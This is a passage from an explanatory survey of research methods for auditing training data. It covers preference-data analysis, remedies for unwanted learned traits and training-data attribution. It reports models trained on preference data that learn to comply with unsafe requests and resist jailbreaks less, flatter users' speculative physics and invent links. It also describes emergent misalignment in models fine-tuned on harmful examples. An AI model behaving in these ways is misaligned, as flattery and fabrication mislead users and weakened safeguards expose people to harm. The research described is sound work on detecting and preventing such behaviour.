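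A concept may also be missing because someone removed it on purpose. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 Llama latents came with descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. An auditor who used these latents to search for dangerous instructions might find none and be too confident that the dataset contains none. A simple check is to plant a few examples of the concept in the dataset. If the search misses them, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

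Specialised data may require a different model to represent it. For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the autoencoder on the target domain, perhaps with a more suitable network than CLIP. Their lower scores for emotions and textures suggest that CLIP represents some things poorly even in ordinary photographs.

Wrong names cause a different problem, because a correct count may be for a different concept than the one named. Jiang and colleagues tested how well latents could retrieve texts with a given property, with people's typical questions in mind. When they searched for brief replies, the best-matching latent was one for *instructions* to be brief, and retrieval was worse than with a standard search method. The two concepts have nearly the same name but occur in different texts. In other cases, the latents were better than ordinary text search at distinguishing texts that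 have a property from texts that mention it. In a search for replies stuck in a repetitive loop, text search returned a discussion of loops, while the latents returned a reply that repeated the same French words.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, describe how automatic naming, a common method, can fail. They trained an autoencoder on words in context, together with the probabilities that two language models gave each word, to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each group of words and then checked its own names. Some names were still slightly wrong, so the researchers corrected them by hand. They discarded other groups because the examples had nothing clear in common, or because fewer than ten of the examples (up to 50 per group) fitted the name. In a dataset audit, it makes sense to read examples from the audited dataset for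 every concept in the final report. Jiang and colleagues found that renaming latents with examples from similar data improved retrieval.

### Correlations that no model learned

As the captioned cabs showed, a model may make little use of a correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, therefore searches the data for correlations first and then tests which of them the classifier relies on. It calls an attribute spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability in the training data:

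P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label)

In a finite dataset, nearly every attribute meets this definition to some degree, which makes the second step essential.

Choi and Lim offer a quick check that needs no new images. They divide a class's test images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts are each stronger or weaker than their averages in the training images. They did this for 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was generally highest on images where both concepts were strong, followed by those where only the target was strong, those where only the bias was strong, and those where neither was.

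The most informative comparison is between the first two groups. The target is strong in both, but the usual background is present in one and weak in the other. If a classifier is right for 90% of turtles on beaches and 70% of equally clear turtles elsewhere, it may rely on the beach. But turtles in the water may be harder to recognise because they are further away or partly hidden. Replacing the background in the same pictures, as in the section on measuring reliance, would show whether the background itself affects the classifier's accuracy.

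## Describing preference data and predicting what a model will learn from it

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour largely with *preference data*, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person or a model judged better. Some developers use the pairs to train a reward model to score responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Others train the chatbot directly on the pairs, making the better response in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

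Each preference pair records which response the judge preferred, but not why. Suppose someone asks what to pack for a week in Rome. Response A is a cheerful bulleted list that includes advice about shoes, and response B is two plain paragraphs that end by asking about the time of year. A judge who picks A may have liked the list, the tone, the advice about shoes or the lack of a question, and training on the pair can strengthen any of these. One pair isn't enough to tell which property mattered, but thousands of pairs can narrow it down if these properties don't always appear together.

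### Measurable and expressed preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish *measurable preferences*, which are properties that differ between the two responses in a pair, from *expressed preferences*, which are properties that predict which response won. If the two responses in every pair share the same outlook, whether secular or traditional, the labels can't show which outlook annotators prefer.

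The method has three steps:

1. *Find the differences.* A text embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting B's list from A's represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these differences using 32 latents, about four of which are active for each pair. Latents can be negative, as in Zhu and colleagues' design, so a "bulleted list" latent is positive when A has the list and negative when B does.
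2. *Name them.* GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a latent has a large value and describes what distinguishes the responses. GPT-5-mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs, answering +1 if it fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. Description fidelity here is the correlation between these answers and the latent's values. The method drops any latent for which the correlation isn't statistically significant.
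3. *Relate them to the labels.* A logistic regression estimates how the chance that A wins changes with each latent, while holding the difference in length fixed.

The regression is

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the latent's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If β = 0.4, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.4 ≈ 1.49. If A had a 50% chance, its odds would rise from 1 to 1.49 and its probability to 1.49 / 2.49 ≈ 60%. If A had a 90% chance, its odds would rise from 9 to 13.4 and its probability only to 93%. The model includes ℓ because people often prefer longer responses, and β for a latent such as "gives examples" would otherwise include some of the effect of length.

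A dictionary of 32 latents is small compared with the tens of thousands that researchers use for language models. Movva and colleagues chose this size because larger dictionaries contained more near-duplicates and predicted the labels no better. But in one dataset, increasing the size from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described latents from 24 to 72, so the larger dictionary is probably better for finding rare problems.

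The names also describe the latents only loosely. On average, about 20 of the 32 latents passed the fidelity test, compared with 5 when principal components (the main directions in which the differences vary) replaced the autoencoder. But the mean correlation was only 0.33, and with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs with a range of latent values before relying on a name.

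Because the first two steps don't use the labels, a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to annotate it. In two of the datasets in the study, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's come from one model told to write four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. Only Community Alignment could help a developer learn much about which of those values people favour.

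### What annotators preferred

The study covers seven datasets. It leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The table shows some of the expressed preferences. LMArena is a public website where users compare chatbots, HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data uses upvotes on comments as labels.

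| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
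| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The change in win rate compares how often a response wins when it has more of the property than its rival with how often it wins when it has less. Since the order of the two responses is random, a change of −31 points means that a refusing response wins roughly 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%.

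Many measurable properties had little effect. In the full lists in the preprint by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), only 7 of LMArena's 22 well-described latents had a significant effect, compared with 15 of 24 for HH-RLHF and 29 of 31 for Community Alignment. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets and small effects reach significance more easily there.

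The datasets also reflect conflicting preferences. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators favoured refusing unethical requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Developers often mix such datasets, and the opposing preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

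These results are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the properties caused people's choices. The sustainability result, for example, is unlikely to reflect hostility to environmentalism, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left. In the examples, someone asks for a stylish outfit for a formal event and gets a recommendation to rent one for the sake of the planet. People probably rejected the response because it didn't answer the question. But a model can learn a property that didn't cause the choices. A reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it, which would be a spurious correlation in the sense used here.

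An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. The coefficient β for using prose instead of lists varied across annotators, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Zero is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, so a bit under a fifth of annotators prefer prose (the study's own estimate is 18%).

Much the same method also works on labels from AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to describe each latent from five pairs, then tests the description on 100 more.

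### How much the named concepts explain

To see how much of people's preferences the latents capture, Movva and colleagues predicted the preference labels from the latents alone and compared the results with those of a reward model trained on the full text. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair where people preferred response A than to a random pair where they preferred response B.

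| Dataset | Reward model | Latents | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

An earlier study of six datasets, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, similarly found that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal embeddings can predict. A short list of named concepts predicts preferences nearly as well as a reward model on LMArena, but it misses most of what the reward model learns on HH-RLHF.

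One likely reason is that the value of a property depends on the prompt. Refusing is good when someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and bad when they ask how to boil an egg, but the regression gives refusal a single coefficient. When the researchers let the effect of a response's embedding depend on the prompt, AUC for HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied the same dataset using measures such as length, refusal and toxicity, and also found that each had a weak effect on its own and that combinations mattered more. The labels are hard to predict in any case, since none of the ten language models they tried reached an AUC of 0.74 without these extra measures.

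Some of the gap may consist of preferences that people can't easily put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models trained directly on texts with models that saw only scores on written criteria. They used 317 million real judgements, such as upvotes, prizes and conference acceptances. Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. If that holds for chatbot responses, adding more named concepts will narrow the gap but not close it.

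Movva and colleagues also checked the latents against annotators' written explanations. Across 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active latents, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents. The second figure estimates how often matches occur by chance, so the evidence is the 27-point difference. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive latents and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful.

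Inverse Constitutional AI instead asks a language model to propose principles directly from the pairs. When each method supplied ten concepts for each of five datasets, 43 of the 50 concepts from latents significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The language model's principles were more general, and none of them showed that LMArena's users favoured unsafe responses.

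### Changing the labels

The latent for refusals on LMArena is most active in pairs where one response properly declines a toxic request and the other carries it out. Users overwhelmingly chose the response that carried it out. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this latent was strongest and trained a new reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original reward model had systematically preferred unsafe responses. The new model's scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, hardly changed.

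This is a large effect from a small edit, but the test measured it in a reward model, not in a chatbot trained with that model. The edit also replaces users' choices with the ones the developer thinks they should have made. That seems right for toxic requests but would be much harder to defend for a latent about political opinions.

The same edit affects LMArena's chatbot rankings, which are based on the votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, enough to raise its expected win rate in an even match from 50% to about 66%. More than half of the 30 chatbots' ratings changed by at least 50 points.

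### Predicting what training will change

A model may not learn every correlation in its data, so in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted what a model would learn from a preference dataset and then trained one to check. The dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example responses, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model.

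Their sparse autoencoder reads the fine-tuned model's own activations, so it describes the data in concepts that this model already represents. To find concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses, they:

1. Group latents that tend to be active together, which gives 814 groups. One covers scripture, worship and other aspects of Judaism and Christianity.
2. Group the pairs by which concepts appear in either response, ignoring which response won. This gives 512 groups of pairs.
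3. Score each latent in each pair: +1 if it is clearly active only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over each group of latents.
4. Compare the average inside one group of pairs with the average over all the other pairs, using Welch's test:

z = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the refusal latents average −0.15 in 400 pairs about weapons and −0.03 in the other 246,000, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both. The difference is −0.12 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.02, so z = −6. Preferred responses in these pairs contain fewer refusals than elsewhere, and training should make the model refuse less often on this subject.

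Ignoring which response won in step 2 keeps the test from being circular, because groups built from differences between winners and losers would automatically show those differences. Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, if preferred responses are usually longer, almost every latent will be active in them more often.

There are about 417,000 combinations of latent groups and pair groups, so chance alone would produce around 26 with z beyond ±4 and practically none beyond ±6. Pairs that share a template aren't independent, which inflates z. Bhalla and colleagues keep only differences that have the same sign in two halves of the data. Pure noise would pass that check half the time, so it helps that they also rank the results by the smaller of the two differences.

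A second version of the test selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a concept and measures how their preferred responses differ from their rejected ones, compared with the rest of the data. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones, which a count of refusals over the whole dataset would combine.

To check the predictions, they compared the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (R² = 0.9). For the version that starts from prompts, R² was 0.58. Its groups often contain only about 260 pairs (0.1% of the data), which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Both figures come from one model and from prompts like those in training, so they don't show how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar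 prompts.

One prediction did hold on separate benchmarks. The test found groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards. After training, the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those safeguards. DPO made all four models examined, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests less often. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, so training seems to have reduced refusals in general.

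The prompt-based version found rarer problems. The preferred responses flattered users who proposed speculative physics, complied with questionable requests for fan fiction, identified which benchmark a question came from, and included links when the topic was sensitive. After DPO, the model did all four more often, and nearly all the links it gave were invented.

### Four remedies

Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with a reward r. If training also penalises moving away from the original model, with strength β (unrelated to the regression coefficient above), the best possible model satisfies

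new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1.0 and 1.5, where the extra 0.5 is entirely due to emojis. With β = 0.5, the response with emojis becomes e^(0.5/0.5) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, so its share rises from 50% to 73%. If something else accounts for the emojis during training, the model has no reason to change. There are four ways to arrange this:

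- *Filtering data* removes the pairs, or just the words, in which the unwanted concept explains the preference.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction such as "use plenty of emojis" to the training prompts. The model can then produce the emojis because of the instruction, without changing its general habits. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.
- *Steering activations* adds the direction for emojis to the model's activations during training. This makes emojis likely already, so training has less reason to increase them. Developers stop adding the direction afterwards.
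- *Reshaping the reward* subtracts a score for the concept: r′ = r − λs. With s = 0.5 for the response with emojis and λ = 1, both responses in the example have a reward of 1.0 and stay equally likely.

To test the remedies, the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B five unwanted traits, one at a time: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the example responses to show it. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. These changes were enough to teach every trait. In the goblin experiment, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of test questions.

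All four remedies substantially reduced the traits when the researchers applied them during DPO, although removing individual words was less reliable for traits that spread over a whole response. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew exactly which trait to look for and had a direction that detected it almost perfectly. They then tried the remedies on problems that Dolci itself causes.

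### Where the remedies fell short

Filtering can stop a model from learning something, but it can't strengthen a concept beyond what the data supports. It is also only as precise as the classifier that chooses what to remove. In one experiment, researchers tried to reduce a single kind of formatting, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Filtering individual words worked well overall, but with a linear classifier it also reduced other kinds of formatting. Filtering with sparse autoencoder latents affected other formatting less, but it also removed less of the target, perhaps because a concept like "bold" is split across several latents.

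Inoculation prompting had worked on the planted traits, but it did not consistently improve refusal of harmful requests, and the researchers left it out of that comparison.

The researchers first tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model while it processed the preferred responses. After training, the refusal direction influenced the model less than before, which suggests that training had partly cancelled the intervention. Adding the refusal direction while the model processed the rejected responses worked better. Some of these responses were proper refusals, and the steering gave the model another way to account for them. Reshaping the reward still gave better results than steering.

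Reshaping the reward was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without a similar increase for harmless ones. A larger λ strengthened the effect. But reshaping did little to reduce sycophancy in general, which was already high before DPO. Increasing λ only brought sycophancy back to roughly its pre-DPO level, and very large values reduced the model's general abilities. Dolci's pairs contain few clear examples of sycophancy outside physics, so the method may have had too little to act on. Making the model more playful was much easier, though it caused some loss of its other abilities.

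None of the remedies dealt well with the four problems tied to particular prompts. The best remedy for each problem reduced it on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. The theory behind the remedies assumes that concepts are independent, but flattery about physics combines a subject with a behavior that also appears elsewhere.

An auditor who examines only the preference data can also miss the likely source of a behaviour, as the fan fiction example shows. After the researchers removed the pairs that matched a list of suspicious patterns, DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. When they searched the examples from the earlier fine-tuning stage, they found a much larger group of the same kind of story. The model may have learned the habit at that stage, and other fan fiction among the pairs may then have strengthened it.

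## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Bhalla and colleagues found a likely source for the fan fiction habit by searching earlier training data for similar stories. Training data attribution is meant to establish whether such examples helped cause a behaviour. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model and measure what changes, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. *Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate that change from a single trained model.

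### The influence function

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε in that average. The best weights shift slightly, and so does any behaviour φ that depends on them, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of z is the rate at which φ changes as ε grows from zero:

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

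- ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z rises with each of the model's weights. Training on z moves the weights the opposite way, which explains the minus sign.
- H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement in directions where the loss on the whole dataset would rise quickly and enlarges it in directions where the loss would rise slowly.
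- ∇φ lists how fast the behaviour changes with each weight. Its product with the movement gives the change in φ.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with ∇L(z) = (−0.4, 0.1) and ∇φ = (3, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5. Then H⁻¹∇L(z) = (−0.4/2, 0.1/0.5) = (−0.2, 0.2), and the influence is −(3 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.2) = 0.4. This is positive, so giving z more weight in training would raise φ. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so with 1,000 examples φ would fall by about 0.0004. Papers differ on the sign, often because their φ is a loss, so it's worth checking whether a high score means that an example encourages the behaviour.

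For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. K-FAC, a common method, approximates H using much smaller matrices for each layer.

The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that neural networks rarely reach one, and that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

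### Why a single output returns its own wording

Suppose a chatbot flatters someone who has written a poem about autumn, and an auditor wants to know where the flattery came from. If φ is the log-probability of that reply, ∇φ is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens, many of which are about leaves and rhymes. Training examples about autumn affect many of the same weights, and the formula doesn't separate their influence on the flattery from their influence on the rest of the reply.

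Kowal and colleagues show this with a fine-tuned model that was asked about getting revenge. It recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder latents and added up each group's influence. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they measured influence on a direction for "evil" instead, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

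Keyword search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

### From an output to a concept

Concept Influence, the method Kowal and colleagues propose, keeps the formula and changes φ. Instead of the loss on a test answer, φ is the activation of a concept vector:

φ = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is one layer's activation for a test input x, and v is the direction for a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The gradient now identifies the weights that move the activation towards the trait. The method still needs test inputs. These were the fine-tuned model's own most harmful responses, and using the top five instead of the top one made little difference.

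This takes as long as ordinary influence, so they simplify it in two steps. The first step replaces H with the identity matrix and does the same with the matrix that links the test input to the training example. What remains is roughly how far the training example pushes the layer's activation along v. They approximate that push by comparing the training response y with the response y′ that the model would give to the same prompt:

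projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and others, 2025) had already introduced this measure for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The second step drops the model's own response, leaving the dot product v · a(x, y).

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for "evil" in a layer of two numbers, and the training data includes these two examples:

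| Training example | Activation, training response | Activation, model's own response | Dot product | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot for a crime novel | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.0) | 2.4 | 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7 |
| Dangerous medical advice | (1.0, 1.0) | (−0.5, 0.0) | 1.4 | 1.4 − (−0.3) = 1.7 |

The dot product ranks the crime novel higher because its content is darker. But the model would have written a similar plot anyway, so it has little to learn from the example. The projection difference ranks the medical advice higher because the model's own answer would have been safe.

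Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Dot product | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |

At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the dot product and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence. The real gap is larger because the times for the two slowest methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian. The projection difference takes longer than the dot product mainly because the model has to generate its own response to every prompt. Both shortcuts use the model as it is before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen data before training on it.

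### Filtering out the harmful examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained the models. A language model then scored the retrained models for "evil" and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

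Removing the top examples substantially lowered the trait scores, and training on only the top 10–20% could make a model considerably more harmful than training on everything. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Examples in the harmful half of a dataset therefore vary in how harmful they are, and a filter that only sorts examples into good and bad would miss this.

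Concept Influence was the best method for Qwen's evil score on all four datasets. The ranking was less clear elsewhere. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference worked best on the opinions and medical advice datasets, and the dot product did well on the same two with Llama.

The dot product sometimes failed completely on the flawed maths. In one of these examples, a girl sells half as many clips in May as in April, and the solution doubles the number instead of halving it. The text doesn't resemble evil, so its activation probably hardly points along v. Training on many such answers can still change how a model behaves, and gradient-based methods are more likely to detect this. The shortcuts are most reliable when the harmful data resembles the behaviour it causes.

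Real data is less tidy, so they also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which is toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the dot product ranked as safest gave the best result, with an instruction-following score that was also 67 but an evil score of only 0.8.

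This is a very good result for the method that takes the least compute, though both evil scores are low on a scale of 100. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so part of the drop may come from training on less data. Training on a random 5% as well would show how much the ranking adds.

### Tracing concepts in image models

The same problem arises in image generators, where it matters for copyright. Suppose a model draws Pikachu in pencil. The character's owner wants to know which training images taught the model Pikachu, but attribution for the whole picture mostly returns other pencil drawings. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. It compares the model's prediction for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its prediction for "pencil drawing". The difference represents Pikachu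 and replaces the whole image in the influence formula. The method can trace a concept in general or as it appears in one picture. For a generated dog that looks like a bulldog, the second version retrieves training images of bulldogs.

One test of Concept-TRAK used a model trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, which then had to draw red triangles, a combination it had never seen. The test measured how many of the ten top-ranked training images had the right shape when the query was about shape, and the right colour when it was about colour. Concept-TRAK averaged 85%. Two methods that attribute the whole image retrieved blue triangles for both queries, so they got every shape right and every colour wrong, averaging 50%. When the model drew combinations it had seen in training, all three methods were right every time.

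In another test, an image generator learned a new token from a few example pictures, and researchers measured how well each method could find those pictures among 100,000 others. An earlier method, TRAK, found 4% of them, and Concept-TRAK found 95.5%. The largest single gain, from 56.4%, came from rescaling the gradients so that no step of the denoising process dominated. The researchers knew the source of the concept in this test because they had supplied it. The shapes test, by contrast, shows only that the retrieved images contain the concept, not that the model would have been worse without them.

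Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did retrain models in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained small classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted concept vectors for "snake" and for a texture in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds on a plain background. They then used the attribution method TRAK to rank the training images by their importance to each concept. For "snake", the highest-ranked images for an early layer had snake-like textures, while those for deeper layers showed whole snakes.

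Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks and fitted new vectors. The new vectors detected both concepts as accurately as before, even though 10,000 images is about 8% of the training set and more than four times the number of snake pictures in it. They conclude that the networks learn a concept from many examples and don't depend on a few particular ones.

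The evidence is suggestive but limited. The texture had only 20 test images, so one image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. The new vectors were also fitted on the original snake pictures, so the result shows only that the retrained networks could still separate snakes from other things, perhaps using features learned from lizards and fish. The networks may not have learned about snakes from the remaining data.

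In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for a network that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap pictures. Nobody had trained it to recognise sex, but they found a direction that separated males from females with an AUC of 0.91 on gorillas it had not seen. The network also seems to use this direction. When they pushed activations along it towards the opposite sex, the closest match among other gorillas changed to one of that sex for 24% of the pictures, compared with less than 4% for random directions.

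They then asked which training pictures made up the direction. The score that a linear classifier gives a new picture is a sum of contributions from training pictures:

contribution of picture i = λᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ and x are the activations of the training picture and the new one, and λᵢ is larger for pictures that are hard to classify. Blackbacks, young males that resemble adult females, appeared about four times as often among the main contributors as in the training data. But leaving out all the pictures of any one gorilla and refitting the classifier changed the AUC by at most 0.016. Leaving out some of the largest contributors even improved it. A picture can therefore help to determine a direction without being necessary for it.

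Neither measure identifies where the concept came from. The network started from DINOv3, a general image model that separated male and female gorillas about as well before training on labelled individuals as after it, so the concept more likely came from DINOv3's original training data. The method did show that in pictures of females nursing an infant, part of the evidence for "female" came from the infant, which may be a fault.

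### Ranking, agreement and retraining

Many studies support an attribution method by showing that its top-ranked examples look relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether this is a fair standard. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the test questions that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. They then checked how many of the ten top-ranked examples came from the removed sentences. With the best method for each case, the share was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. Keyword search found the reflexives every time, because the test compared sentences that differed only in a word like "himself".

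Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, two-thirds of the top examples mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A ranking can therefore be right even when its top examples seem irrelevant, and it can be wrong even when they seem relevant, since an example may contain the concept without having taught it to the model.

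Agreement between methods is another kind of evidence. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds: those based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Among pairings of different kinds, only shared words with text embeddings exceeded 65%.

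Two methods of the same kind can agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that the choice of method affects the answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any results.

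Retraining without the data is the strongest test because it measures what attribution is meant to estimate. It needs a control that removes the same number of random examples, since any change to the data alters the model a little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), influence functions often failed this test. The researchers ranked ordinary fine-tuning data by its influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted 2.5% of the examples or doubled their weight, then retrained four language models with the data in the same order each time. The effects were inconsistent, no better than those of random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

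Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the models much more. The table shows a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests. It gives scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests, and higher scores mean a safer model. The model trained on the original data scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Examples ranked as most favourable to refusing | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
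| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples weakened refusals less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the refusal score. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if these examples had caused the refusals. Rewriting them did have a larger effect than rewriting random examples, so the ranking identified places where a new response would change the model. That may help a developer who wants to fix a behaviour. But rewriting adds new information to the data, so it can't show that the original examples caused the refusals.

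These results seem to conflict with the experiments of Kowal and colleagues, in which filtering worked. It probably worked there because half of each dataset was written to be harmful, so removing the top examples took away much of the material from which the model learned the behaviour. In ordinary data, the model may also learn it from the examples that remain.

### When no small set of examples is responsible

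*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces induction heads back to training examples. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more likely. The most influential training examples were full of repetition, such as XML and LaTeX code. The researchers removed or repeated up to 10% of the examples during the period when the heads normally form. Removing the most influential ones delayed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, while removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect.

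So the ranking passed the retraining test, but the heads eventually became about equally strong in every case. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in that period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the selected examples mostly affect how fast the heads form, and that the ability comes from the training data as a whole.

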